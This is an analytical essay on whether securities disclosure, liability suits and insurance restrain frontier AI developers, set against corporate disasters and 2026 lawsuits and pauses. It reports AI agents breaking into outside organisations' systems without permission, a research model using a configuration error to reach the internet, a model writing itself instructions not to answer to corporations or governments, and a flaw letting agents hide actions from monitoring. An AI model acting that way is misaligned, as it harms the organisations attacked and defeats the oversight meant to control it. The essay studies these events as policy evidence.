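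GM said it ended its support because of growing competition and the time and money the business would need. Cruise's main rival, Waymo, was by then giving more than 150,000 paid rides a week. Cruise fell behind largely because of its suspended permit, which took away a year of driverless service while most of its costs continued. The suspension was probably the main reason Cruise's cars stopped, and the losses the main reason GM withdrew, though liability may have made GM somewhat less patient.

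The false report still helped turn a bad accident into a suspension. Cruise had to tell the truth to a regulator that could act immediately, without proof that the omission had moved GM's share price. No American agency issues a licence for frontier AI models that it could suspend in the same way.

### The payments beside the revenue

Revenue in this table is for the year the company agreed to the payment, except in the two marked rows, which use the year of the accident. The BP total accumulated over several years.

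| Company and payment | Amount | Who received it | Annual revenue | Share of revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boeing, SEC penalty (2022) | $200 million | Investors | $66.6 billion | 0.3% |
| Boeing, directors' settlement (2021) | $237.5 million | Boeing, from insurers | $62.3 billion | 0.4% |
| Boeing, criminal settlement (2021) | $2.5 billion | Mostly airlines and families | $62.3 billion | 4% |
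| Vale, SEC settlement (2023) | $55.9 million | The SEC | $41.8 billion | 0.1% |
| Vale, Minas Gerais settlement (2021) | About $7 billion | The state and affected communities | $54.5 billion | 13% |
| BP, Texas City victims* | At least $1.6 billion | Injured people and families | $240 billion | 0.7% |
| BP, Texas City criminal fine (2009) | $50 million | The US government | $239 billion | 0.02% |
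| BP, SEC penalty (2012) | $525 million | Investors | $376 billion | 0.1% |
| BP, Deepwater Horizon in total* | About $65 billion | Governments, businesses, residents and cleanup contractors | $297 billion | 22% |
| Cruise, fines (2024) | $2.1 million | Government agencies | $187 billion (GM) | 0.001% |

The companies paid the SEC about $781 million in total, less than a tenth of the $10 billion cost of delaying a model in the earlier theoretical example. A manager who expected only penalties of that size would have little reason to delay. The larger payments were for harm to outsiders, and Boeing's largest cost came from the grounding of its plane.

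### The accidents that did not happen

These cases can disprove the claim that a company will be careful once it has had to pay for a disaster, but they can't show how often liability fails. Suppose that, of 100 companies with dangerous products, ten would have a disaster in the next decade if nobody could sue them. If the threat of lawsuits prevents six of those disasters, liability has worked rather well. But a historian who studies only disasters will find four companies that were liable and caused one anyway, and may conclude that liability doesn't work.

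Hindsight adds to the problem. Lawyers who search 630,000 pages after a crash will nearly always find a warning that somebody ignored. Judging whether the warnings at Boeing were unusual would require the same kinds of documents from manufacturers whose planes didn't crash, and shareholders rarely see those.

Exxon's tanker *Exxon Valdez* spilled about 11 million gallons of oil off Alaska in 1989, which cost the company billions of dollars. Exxon then built a strict safety system. In 2006 it abandoned Blackbeard, a very deep well in the Gulf of Mexico, after spending more than $180 million on it, because its engineers thought the pressure was too dangerous. Some people in the industry mocked Exxon as timid. Two years later another company, McMoRan, drilled the same well deeper without a blowout. Exxon may have prevented a disaster that McMoRan was lucky to escape, or it may have given up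 its $180 million investment unnecessarily.

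## Lawsuits and enforcement against AI developers

Ten US states had sued OpenAI over safety by early December 2026: Florida in June, eight others in October and California in November. Free Press Journal's *Eight US States Sue OpenAI, Say ChatGPT Is 'Hurting Kids'* reports that private plaintiffs had also filed dozens of suits claiming that ChatGPT helped users plan mass shootings or other violence. Safety lawsuits against AI developers have led to a few early rulings and at least one settlement, but apparently no verdict that a frontier developer lied about safety or that its model injured someone.

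| Who acted | Against whom | Main ground | Result so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mother of a 14-year-old, 2024 | Character.AI and Google | Defective product, negligence | Most claims survived in 2025; settled in 2026 |
| Victims of a Florida university shooting, 2026 | OpenAI | Defective product, among others | OpenAI has asked the court to dismiss |
| Florida, June 2026 | OpenAI and Sam Altman | Deceptive trade practices, negligence, nuisance | Request to restrict new models undecided on 12 November |
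| Eight states, October 2026 | OpenAI | Consumer protection, nuisance | No ruling reported |
| Federal Trade Commission, 2026 | Anthropic and OpenAI | Possible consumer-protection violations | Investigation open |
| Four nonprofits, November 2026 | Five developers | Unfair competition, nuisance | No ruling reported |
| California, November 2026 | OpenAI | Failure to contain experimental systems | OpenAI disputes the allegations |

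### Investor claims

The SEC and investors have mostly pursued companies that exaggerated what their AI could do. In March 2024 two investment advisers, Delphia and Global Predictions, paid the SEC a combined $400,000 after claiming to use AI in ways they didn't. In January 2025 the agency settled with Presto Automation, which had said its drive-through system eliminated the need for staff to take orders, although people still helped with most of them. In April 2025 the SEC and federal prosecutors accused the founder of Nate, a shopping app, of raising more than $42 million by claiming that AI completed customers' purchases when contract workers completed them by hand.

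It is fairly easy to prove that a person, rather than a machine, took an order. Proving that a developer's safeguards are weaker than it told investors is much harder, so these cases provide little evidence of how a court would treat a safety claim.

Cornerstone Research, a consultancy that tracks securities suits, counted 7 AI-related class actions in 2023, 15 in 2024 and 12 in the first half of 2025. Apple shareholders filed one in June 2025 over the company's statements about when its AI improvements to Siri would arrive.

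No investor suit over a frontier developer's safety claims has drawn as much attention as the state cases, before or since the SpaceX and Anthropic listings, though a smaller one may exist. Anthropic's shares rose on their first day of trading, so a Section 11 suit against the company would be early. A claim against SpaceX could end up in arbitration, where the public might never hear of it.

### State laws against false safety claims

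California's SB 53, which took effect on 1 January 2026, forbids frontier developers to make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risks from their models or how they manage those risks. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million also must not mislead people about whether they follow their own safety frameworks. The state doesn't have to prove that the developer intended to mislead, that anyone relied on the statement or that the share price fell, but the law exempts statements that were reasonable and made in good faith.

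SB 53 defines a risk as catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in property damage. Lost share value, the only loss recoverable under Section 11, doesn't count as property damage.

SB 53 also makes it harder for a developer to avoid liability by withdrawing its specific claims. A large developer must publish a framework, and if it makes a material change, it must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days. Any material weakening must therefore be made public, though a developer can still write a weak framework from the start.

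The penalty is at most $1 million per violation, and only the state attorney general can sue for it. The developer in the earlier example, whose new model earns $100 million a day, would take in $1 million in about 14 minutes.

New York's RAISE Act contains a similar ban but does not take effect until 1 January 2027. It allows penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

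It is unclear whether California has ever enforced SB 53's ban on false statements. The best-known accusation under the law came in February 2026, when the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had released a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex, without the safeguards that its own framework required for a model with strong hacking abilities. OpenAI replied that the framework's wording was ambiguous and that it required those safeguards only if the model could also work on its own for long periods. A developer that writes its own rules can often make this sort of argument, and the exemption for reasonable statements strengthens it.

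### Florida and the eight states

The states have relied mainly on consumer-protection law, which is older and carries much larger potential penalties. Florida sued first, on 1 June. The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) quotes OpenAI's statement that safety is "core to our mission", its assurances to parents, and Altman's description of GPT-5 as a "team of Ph.D. level experts in your pocket". The state alleges that ChatGPT is unreliable and has encouraged suicide and helped mass shooters. According to ABA Journal's *Florida AG brings 'first-in-the-nation state-led lawsuit' against OpenAI and its CEO*, the ten counts include negligence, strict liability, public nuisance and fraudulent misrepresentation, the last against OpenAI alone. Florida is also conducting a criminal investigation. OpenAI has said that ChatGPT isn't responsible for the shooting at Florida State University.

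Courts would probably treat the first of those statements as puffery in an investor suit. Florida's position is somewhat better because the test under its consumer law is whether a reasonable consumer was likely to be misled, and the state needn't prove that any particular person relied on the words. Its complaint also quotes diary entries by OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, that became public during Elon Musk's lawsuit against the company.

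Florida brought its claims only under state law, and in September a federal judge returned the case to state court, as Dickerson (2026) reported in *Judge sends Fla. OpenAI, Altman suit back to state court*. The judge did not rule on whether OpenAI misled anyone.

On 28 September Florida asked the court to bar OpenAI from developing new models without independent safety guardrails, stop it from misrepresenting ChatGPT's safety and keep minors off the service, according to *Stop calling it safe* (Stan, 2026). The motion was still pending on 12 November. Hindustan Times' *Nonprofit groups sue OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceX's AI division* reports that after Florida filed the motion, a spokesperson said OpenAI had paused training its most capable models. OpenAI had already announced that pause by 25 September, so the motion can't have caused it.

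Eight more states sued OpenAI on 14 October: Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia. Each filed in its own state court, alleging that OpenAI had marketed ChatGPT as safe while designing it in ways that exposed children and other vulnerable people to serious risks (Taylor, Friedman and Matelis, 2026, *How State AG Suits Target AI Design With Consumer Laws*). Besides penalties and damages, the states want the courts to forbid OpenAI to develop self-improving models if it can't make sure that they will act in line with human values, according to Report's *8 US states sue OpenAI, claiming ChatGPT harms young users* (2026).

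That last request would constrain frontier development directly, but it fits the rest of the case poorly. Most of the alleged harm comes from conversations between ChatGPT and its users. A judge who finds that OpenAI misled parents can order it to change its advertising, add age checks or redesign the chatbot. An order about AI research would be a big step beyond that, because courts normally match an injunction to the violation the plaintiff has proved. The states also cite OpenAI's hacking incidents, which are more closely related to the request, but those involved experimental agents, and it would be hard to show that the incidents deceived a consumer in Iowa.

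Financial penalties may be the more realistic threat. Florida's statute allows up to $10,000 for each wilful violation, and the state says ChatGPT has millions of users there. If a judge counted one violation for each of 1 million Floridians, the maximum would be $10 billion, the same as the cost of delaying a release in the earlier example. Judges rarely impose penalties near the maximum, but states have obtained very large sums over children's safety. Hindustan Times' *How Florida Took the Lead in Battling Big Tech* mentions an $18 billion settlement with Meta, over claims about its social networks, that Florida and New Mexico refused to join.

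Even a penalty that large would mainly give developers a reason to be careful with children and advertising, since it would not depend on whether they had finished testing a model's hacking abilities.

### The Federal Trade Commission

On 14 October, the day the eight states sued, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) demanded documents from Anthropic and OpenAI. Curi (2026) first reported the demands in *Scoop*, and a spokesperson then confirmed them to CBS News (*FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*). The agency is seeking records on safety incidents, privacy policies and safeguards to look for possible violations of consumer-protection law. It has not accused either company of wrongdoing.

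The FTC can act against unfair or deceptive practices whether or not a company is publicly traded. In 2024 it settled with Evolv over allegedly false claims about what the company's AI security scanners could detect. Many schools had bought the scanners to keep out weapons. Evolv had to let some schools cancel their contracts and stop making unsupported claims.

For a first offence of this kind, the FTC usually can't impose a fine. It typically obtains a 20-year order, and a company that breaks the order faces penalties for each violation. An order requiring OpenAI or Anthropic to have outsiders assess its safeguards could be more effective than a fine. The FTC can also demand internal documents before filing a complaint, which private investors can't do, and those documents may be useful in other cases.

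Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026) cites a Euronews report that the EU's AI Office sent both companies requests for information about agents that hacked outside organisations, though lawyers disagree about whether the EU's AI Act applies.

### Deaths and injuries

The most informative ruling on harm liability so far came in a case against Character.AI, which lets users talk to fictional characters. Megan Garcia sued the company and Google in October 2024 after her 14-year-old son, who had become deeply attached to a Character.AI chatbot, killed himself. Character.AI asked the court to dismiss the case, arguing that the First Amendment bars liability for allegedly harmful speech (*Interactive AI Chatbot Liability*, 2026).

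In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway let most of the claims go ahead. She said she was not prepared, at that stage, to hold that a chatbot's output is speech. She also allowed Garcia to treat the app as a product, at least for alleged defects in its design rather than the ideas it expressed. Garcia settled with both companies in January 2026 on undisclosed terms, so no higher court reviewed the ruling and no jury decided what caused the death.

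OpenAI is now contesting the same points over the 2025 shooting at Florida State University. In October it told a federal court that a chatbot isn't liable for the criminal use of factual information and that ChatGPT isn't a product (Field, 2026, *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*). A widow replied that the First Amendment doesn't protect the company (Law360, *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*). After the victims amended their complaints, OpenAI asked the court in late November to dismiss those too (Mathur-Ashton, 2026, *OpenAI Says Amended FSU Shooting Claims Still Fail*).

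If ChatGPT isn't a product, victims lose the claim closest to strict liability and have to prove that OpenAI was careless. They would also have to overcome the argument that the gunman, not the company, caused the deaths. Neither argument would help a developer much if its own agent broke into a hospital's computers, because the developer couldn't blame a human criminal for the harm.

Some of the families allege that OpenAI took risks in order to compete. The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide in 2025, allege that OpenAI compressed months of planned safety testing of GPT-4o into about a week so that it could launch the model a day before a Google event. One of the complaints over the Florida shooting also alleges that OpenAI reduced testing to release models sooner. OpenAI denies responsibility for the deaths, and no court has decided whether it cut testing as alleged.

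These suits could test whether liability constrains a developer's release schedule. If one reaches trial, the jury would probably see messages in which managers discussed the launch date, and a large verdict would put a dollar figure on the decision to release early. Confidential settlements like Garcia's cost the company money, but other developers don't learn what it did wrong.

### The suit to freeze frontier development

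Four nonprofits, including Public Citizen, sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI unit in San Francisco on 12 November. They want a judge to stop each company from developing or deploying any system more capable than its best on that date, and from letting AI systems direct research into more capable ones, according to Hetzscholdt (2026), in *Four nonprofits are suing OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, and SpaceX*.

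The suit relies on California's Unfair Competition Law, which lets private plaintiffs seek an injunction but not damages. A business practice is unlawful under that statute if it breaks some other law. Bot Mutiny lists the five practices that the nonprofits challenge: building AI that improves itself, developing artificial general intelligence or superintelligence, and deploying systems that pose catastrophic risks, that hack other people's computers, or that can escape their developers' control. Hacking is already illegal, but no statute forbids developing general intelligence, so the nonprofits have to challenge that practice with vaguer arguments about unfairness and public nuisance. They must also show that they lost money or property because of the companies' conduct.

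Hetzscholdt is sympathetic to the evidence about lost control but thinks the case for this injunction is much harder to make. He says the nonprofits tend to treat an incomplete understanding of a model as an inability to control it, although society permits other complex systems that nobody can predict perfectly. I think he is right about how the court would see it, because a judge who believed the evidence would find it easier to order better containment than to freeze an industry.

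### Whether candour is being penalised

The nonprofits built their case largely from the companies' own words. Platkin LLP's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* quotes Altman's 2015 remark that AI "will probably most likely lead to the end of the world" and Amodei's estimate of a 25% chance that things go "really, really badly". It also cites Anthropic's admission, in a version of its prospectus filed two days before the complaint, that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI accident. Anthropic also warned in the prospectus that its statements about risk might be used against it in litigation.

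The frankest developers mostly don't attract the most lawsuits, which is some evidence that courts and plaintiffs aren't penalising candour. Anthropic has given investors the starkest warnings, but all ten states sued OpenAI. The states' main complaint is that OpenAI was too reassuring, so their suits give developers a reason to warn people more. Caution didn't protect Meta, since the nonprofits sued it even though the complaint's main quotation from Mark Zuckerberg is that superhuman AI raises "many important concerns". There are too few developers for this comparison to settle much, but it suggests that plaintiffs choose their targets for their size and their accidents, and then look for quotations to support their case.

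I am more worried about disclosures of specific incidents, because a company can easily decide not to publish them if it expects them to be used in court, whereas Altman can't take back what he said in 2015. In September OpenAI revealed six "unexpected or concerning" incidents involving its agents, including one in which a model had written itself instructions not to answer to corporations or governments. Excerpts in RadarOnline's *OpenAI Hit With Lawsuit From 8 States Accusing ChatGPT of 'Coaching' Children* (2026) show that Kansas was citing that incident in court by mid-October.

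A developer's support for regulation can also be used against it. Florida argued that OpenAI had publicly endorsed the limits the state was requesting and had "asked the government to tie them to the mast", as quoted by Stan. Slowing down together also carries some legal risk. According to Bot Mutiny, CBS News reported a separate lawsuit that accuses Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceX's AI unit of illegally agreeing to slow AI development. Executives who read both complaints might conclude that it is safest not to discuss AI's dangers or possible remedies in public.

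So far there is no sign that a court has held a developer liable for an honest warning. Developers have instead faced legal fees, bad publicity and the risk of a later ruling. If developers started to say less, that would be better evidence that lawsuits discourage warnings than lawyers quoting them is, but a few weeks is too short a time to tell.

Lawmakers can make reporting incidents less risky for companies without taking away the right to sue. SB 53 requires developers to report critical safety incidents to the state, usually within 15 days, and exempts the reports from public-records requests. Congress went further for aviation by barring plaintiffs from using the National Transportation Safety Board's accident reports in suits for damages, although they can still prove the underlying facts in other ways.

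### What insurers will cover

Insurers have responded to AI mostly by limiting what they might have to pay. Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies from January 2026. The insurer W. R. Berkley drafted a broader exclusion for claims arising from nearly any use or development of AI, meant for policies that cover directors and professional mistakes.

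Insurers mainly worry that one faulty model could harm thousands of policyholders at the same time, because insurance works badly when claims arrive together. A broker at Aon told the *Financial Times* in 2025 that insurers could bear a loss of $400 million or $500 million at one company, but not a mistake by an AI supplier that caused 10,000 losses at once.

The same newspaper reported in October 2025 that OpenAI had bought up to $300 million of insurance for new AI risks, though one of its sources thought the figure was much lower. Insurance of $300 million would cover 15% of the losses from the $2 billion hospital outage in the earlier example. OpenAI and Anthropic were also considering setting aside investors' money for claims, in which case no insurer would have a reason to inspect their work.

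Specialist insurers do inspect the AI products they cover. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, a start-up that insures AI agents, tests them against its own safety standard and offers cover of up to $50 million. Armilla sells policies through Lloyd's of London that pay when an AI product performs much worse than it did when Armilla assessed it. Like the companies that guaranteed Texas oil wells, these insurers have to decide which customers are safe enough to accept. Their coverage limits are suitable for a business that uses a customer-service agent but too low for the developer of a frontier model.

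The exclusions may still put indirect pressure on large developers. A hospital that can't insure itself against its AI agent's mistakes will want the developer to accept liability by contract, and may buy from whichever developer agrees. A start-up with no insurance and little money is in a worse position, and so are the people it might injure.

### The EU's new product liability rules

The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive treats software, including AI systems, as a product, which settles in EU law a question that OpenAI is disputing in Florida. Under the directive, a manufacturer is liable for harm caused by a defect even if it took reasonable care. Member states must apply the rules to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026.

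An injured person still has to prove the defect, the damage and the connection between them, but the directive makes this easier. Once the claimant has a plausible case, a court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence. If the company refuses, the court presumes that the product was defective. If the technology is so complex that proof would be excessively difficult, the court can also presume a defect or a causal connection that the claimant has shown to be likely. The company can try to rebut the presumption. Such a rule could have helped DuPont's neighbours, who needed decades to obtain the evidence against it.

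The directive also partly solves the problem of start-ups that can't pay damages. Suppose a small company builds a medical app on a large developer's model, and a defect in the model leads the app to give advice that injures a patient. The patient can sue the developer as the maker of a defective component and collect the full amount from it if the start-up is bankrupt. Neither company can escape liability to the patient through a contract or terms of service. The old rules let member states cap a manufacturer's total liability for deaths and injuries from identical products at as little as €70 million, and the directive abolished that option.

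The directive's limits matter more for frontier AI. Only individuals can claim, and only for death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property and loss of data that they don't use for professional purposes. If an AI agent disabled a hospital's systems, an injured patient could claim under the directive, but the hospital couldn't. A developer can also defend itself by showing that science could not have revealed the defect while the product was under its control, unless the member state has removed that defence. Developers may often make this argument about models they don't fully understand.

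The directive also applies only to products that a company has placed on the market or put into service. The agents that attacked Hugging Face in July were experimental systems running in OpenAI's own tests. If a similar attack during internal testing destroyed a European family's data next year, the developer could argue that it had never released the product.

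## What AI developers have done under these rules

Several frontier developers slowed parts of their work in 2026 without a court order, although the same companies often released new models within weeks. OpenAI stayed private throughout, but it had a confidential draft prospectus with the SEC from 8 June, so its position over the summer was closer to Anthropic's than its private status suggests.

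| Date (2026) | Decision | Listing status | Stated reason | Sign that disclosure or liability mattered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February | Anthropic drops its pledge to pause without adequate safeguards | Private | Not slowing down while rivals carry on | None stated, but investors could have quoted the old pledge |
| August | OpenAI pauses some training and part of its work on Astra | Private, draft prospectus filed | The Hugging Face attack and Astra's hacking ability | None stated |
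| August | Anthropic pauses riskier training and outside cyber evaluations | Preparing to list | Its own incidents | The prospectus reports the pause |
| By mid-September | Meta delays a Muse model | Listed | Safety and security | None stated |
| 20 September | OpenAI pauses training of its most capable models | Private | A research model reached the internet | OpenAI cited the pause in answer to Florida, after it had begun |
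| 28 September | OpenAI shelves GPT-6.1 Astra | Private | Unauthorised behaviour | None stated |
| Reported 26 October | Anthropic delays training a new model by over a month | Preparing to list | Theft of the model | It came out through the prospectus |
| 9–18 November | Anthropic, Google and OpenAI release new models | All three kinds | New products | None |
| 30 November | Anthropic announces a training delay of at least six weeks | Listed for 11 days | A higher standard of safety | It fits the promise made on listing day |

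The last column is mostly empty, but that is only weak evidence that the rules didn't matter, because a company has little reason to announce that its lawyers prompted a decision.

### OpenAI's pauses

In early August OpenAI paused part of its work on Astra because of the model's hacking ability. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) described this as possibly the first public case of a frontier developer slowing a model specifically over cyber risk. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI said on 18 August that it had also paused some training for two weeks after the July attack, in which its models hacked Hugging Face and four other services. Its largest planned reinforcement learning runs, which train a model by trial and error to earn a reward, were still on hold.

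OpenAI also installed monitoring that alerts staff within 30 minutes of detecting worrying behaviour and stops the work if nobody resolves the alert in that time. Fortune (2026) reported in September that Anthropic had built a similar tool. OpenAI wrote that its new security standards had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research". If that is accurate, OpenAI took fewer risks at its own expense. It also began rewriting its Preparedness Framework, its main safety policy, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). This is harder to count as restraint, because the new policy could be less strict.

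In September a research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access. OpenAI stopped training its most capable models and set teams of AI agents to try to break out of its research environments. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reported that the agents found previously unknown flaws, and that OpenAI fixed them and resumed training on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began. OpenAI announced the restart on 23 October.

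A day earlier, the evaluation groups METR and Redwood Research had published findings from a pilot review of OpenAI's internal systems. One weakness could have let agents keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). OpenAI said it had patched every flaw that affected its production safeguards, though the reviewers hadn't verified the fixes. Although OpenAI was private, this disclosure was more than most listed companies tell their shareholders about a security problem.

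OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra on 28 September after its own researchers raised safety concerns, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. It had planned to release the model in October. On 17 November it released GPT-6.2 Astra, which TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026) lists among that month's launches. Customers therefore waited at most about seven weeks longer than planned for a new flagship. The release dates don't show whether the wait made anyone safer, which depends on how well the newer model stays within its authorised limits.

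Liability for harm may have contributed to these decisions. Once OpenAI knew that its agents could break into outside systems, a lawyer could much more easily portray a second break-in as negligence. But each pause followed a specific discovery about a model, and that discovery would have worried the company's engineers even if nobody could sue.

### Anthropic before its listing

In February 2026, Anthropic came close to adopting competitive risk-taking as a policy. It rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy and dropped a pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. It would no longer pause unless it had a significant lead over its competitors, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026).

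The change also fits the prediction that a developer will withdraw promises expensive to keep before investors can sue over them. An unconditional promise to pause would have been awkward in a prospectus. Still, competition is enough to explain the change. Anthropic later made other promises about pacing that it could easily have avoided, which would be odd if its main worry were investor suits.

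In April, Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos from general release because of the hacking risk. Nolan (2026), in *What Anthropic's too-dangerous-to-release AI model means for its upcoming IPO*, called this an unusual stance for a company reportedly preparing to list, but one that could pay off in the long run. Withholding a model because it is too powerful also shows investors how powerful it is, so the decision may have cost Anthropic less than the lost sales suggest.

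Anthropic's statements in August are harder to reconcile. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported that when OpenAI announced its two-week pause, Anthropic said its own safeguards prevented the misaligned behaviour that might require one. On 31 August Anthropic disclosed that it had halted outside cyber evaluations and paused its riskier training for several weeks. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reported the next day that the company had already resumed most of the work under new safeguards. The pause had therefore probably begun before Anthropic responded to OpenAI's announcement.

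Anthropic could argue that both statements were true. Its incidents involved models it had deliberately run without their normal cyber safeguards, and in one case an outside company had misconfigured the test environment. But someone who read only the first statement would be unlikely to guess that Anthropic had paused anything. The company made the claim even though it had a draft prospectus with the SEC at the time.

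The published prospectus disclosed more, including that Anthropic had delayed pretraining, the first stage of training, for a new frontier model by more than a month. The company wanted better protection against theft of its intellectual property and its model weights, the numbers that store what a model has learned. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic IPO filing reveals month-long AI training pause and security failures* (2026) adds that Anthropic warned investors that such delays could postpone revenue and leave it behind competitors.

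Among the decisions in the table, this one shows the clearest effect of disclosure law, which made the delay public. Nothing suggests that the law caused the delay. Stolen weights could endanger outsiders, but the weights are also the shareholders' most valuable asset, so Anthropic had a commercial reason to protect them.

Two weeks later, ten days before its shares began trading, Anthropic announced new versions of two of its most powerful models (eNCA, *Anthropic launches powerful new models ahead of Wall Street debut*, 2026). Google released three models between 10 and 18 November, and OpenAI released two on 17 November. All three companies launched major models within ten days of one another. Google had been listed since 2004, Anthropic was about to list, and OpenAI was private.

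These launches don't prove that anyone cut safety tests. Mythos 5.2 has fewer cyber and biology safeguards than its sister model, Fable 5.2, but Anthropic offered it only to organisations that passed its checks and, through its security product, to enterprise customers. Anthropic also said that Fable 5.2 blocked about 55% fewer legitimate requests than the previous version, which could mean that its safeguards were better targeted or that they were looser. But if listing makes a developer hold back while its rivals launch, the effect was too small to notice that month.

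### Anthropic's delay after listing

On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. The company would wait longer if safety progress was unsatisfactory by then, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. He said no incident had prompted the decision.

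Anthropic had also postponed some launches and held back full internal use of one advanced model for more testing. UA.News' *US company Anthropic delays AI model training by six weeks* reported that the company had moved dozens of technical employees to safety and security work and was moving more than 100 others. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* said that Anthropic had paused the general release of all new advanced models, but the other reports don't support that.

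Amodei explained that training the next generation would require "a higher standard of alignment and security than we had at that time" (quoted in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*). The abandoned pledge would have required Anthropic to stop in roughly this situation. A month earlier, Zvi Mowshowitz, writing in thezvi, had interpreted the prospectus to mean that Anthropic would admit outside evaluators but otherwise slow down only if the whole industry did. An outsider would not have expected this delay from either the February policy or the prospectus.

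This may be the same delay that Anthropic disclosed in its prospectus. Both announcements mention protecting the weights. Radar Digital's *Anthropic files for IPO and discloses delay in AI training* (2026) points out that the prospectus gave neither a date nor a model for the earlier delay. If the two are the same, Anthropic made the decision before it was listed, and attentive investors had known about it for a month by the second announcement.

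One commenter on StanislavKrym's post asked whether the pause was "safety-washing", since Anthropic might have just finished pretraining one set of models and been about to use its computers for the later stages anyway. Another replied that a whistleblower would probably expose a fake pause. Disclosure law gives that reply some support, because Amodei's explanation was a statement of fact by the head of a listed company, and a knowing falsehood could lead to a Rule 10b-5 suit.

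The delay also looks smaller when compared with Anthropic's pace of progress. METR reviewed internal data, interviewed staff, and found that Anthropic was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year before. If all progress stopped for six weeks, Anthropic would lose about 12% of a year's work and still advance roughly 1.8 times as fast as it had the previous year, and research in fact continued on a smaller scale. *Anthropic's IPO caps an explosive growth period for the AI startup* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) reports that Amodei told CNBC on listing day that Anthropic had previously driven at 60 miles an hour and could now drive at 200, but might choose 90. Taken literally, that is one and a half times the old speed, somewhat slower than METR's estimate.

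Competition seems to limit what Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, will do alone. Anthropic will test a 14-day wait before it uses newly trained models to help build their successors, but Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days.

Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement, to $106.45, but other news could explain the rise. The German article *Anthropic Aktie Prognose* (2026) mentions speculation about strong November revenue, reports of a coming announcement on encryption, and the addition of the shares to global MSCI indices, which obliges some funds to buy them. The price was also already volatile, having touched $73.85 five days earlier, well below the $83 offering price. At most, the rise shows that a six-week delay didn't cause an obvious collapse, which may reassure executives at other companies.

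The offering may have made the delay easier by giving Anthropic enough cash to postpone revenue more comfortably, an effect unrelated to disclosure or liability. It had just raised $81.3 billion, nearly all of it for Anthropic itself, and a private sale of shares had brought in a further $26 billion, according to NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026).

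### How soon each company disclosed its incidents

Four developers have admitted that their models entered other organisations' systems without permission. KTVU's chronology gives the disclosure dates:

| Company | Status at the time | When it happened | When the company disclosed it | What led to the disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Private, draft prospectus filed | Mid-July | 21 July | Hugging Face had already reported an intrusion |
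| Anthropic | Preparing to list | From April | 30 July | A review of 141,000 test runs |
| Meta | Listed | No date given | 5 August | Not stated |
| Google | Listed | May | 18 September | An inquiry from *The Wall Street Journal* |

Google took about four months to disclose, and Anthropic took over three, counting from its earliest incident. But these intervals combine the time a company took to notice the problem with the time it then stayed silent, and only the silence is a failure to disclose. OpenAI announced its responsibility a day after it identified its agents as the likely attackers, but it had little choice because the victim had gone public. Anthropic's disclosure required more of the company, since it had to search its own records and no victim had forced it to disclose. It disclosed nine days after OpenAI's announcement, when journalists and customers were bound to ask every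 developer about similar incidents.

Google's case is the most troubling because Alphabet had already paid $350 million over its handling of the Google+ flaw, yet the public learned of the Gemini incidents because a newspaper asked about them. If Google's managers knew of the incidents when Alphabet reported on its second quarter, and the report described such incidents only as a possibility, investors could cite the Ninth Circuit's Google+ ruling against the company. They would still have to show that the incidents were material, which is doubtful for a company of Alphabet's size.

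Anthropic's prospectus is the clearest example of a developer reporting such incidents to the SEC. It described four models that reached outside systems in sessions lasting 10 to 34 hours, including one that gained access to an individual's personal data. Anthropic had already announced three breaches in July and another incident in September, so although Hindustan Times called the incidents previously undisclosed, probably only the details were new. Disclosure law made it risky to omit the incidents from the public prospectus in October, but it probably doesn't explain why Anthropic made its July announcement almost three months earlier.

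Google and Meta had no equivalent deadline. The SEC requires a listed company to report a material cyber incident within four business days of deciding it is material, but the rule covers only threats to the company's own systems and data. A model could break into someone else's computers without harming its developer's systems, so the rule may not apply. The mine safety rule, by contrast, requires mine owners to report the danger itself.

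OpenAI's later disclosures were slower. Its agents probed US government sites over the summer, but it did not make this public until late September, according to the Associated Press. By late October it had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity tied to its agents. Most of those notices were private, so they helped the recipients, but other companies could learn little from them.

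KTVU's chronology contains no incident at SpaceX, which may mean only that the company looked less hard.

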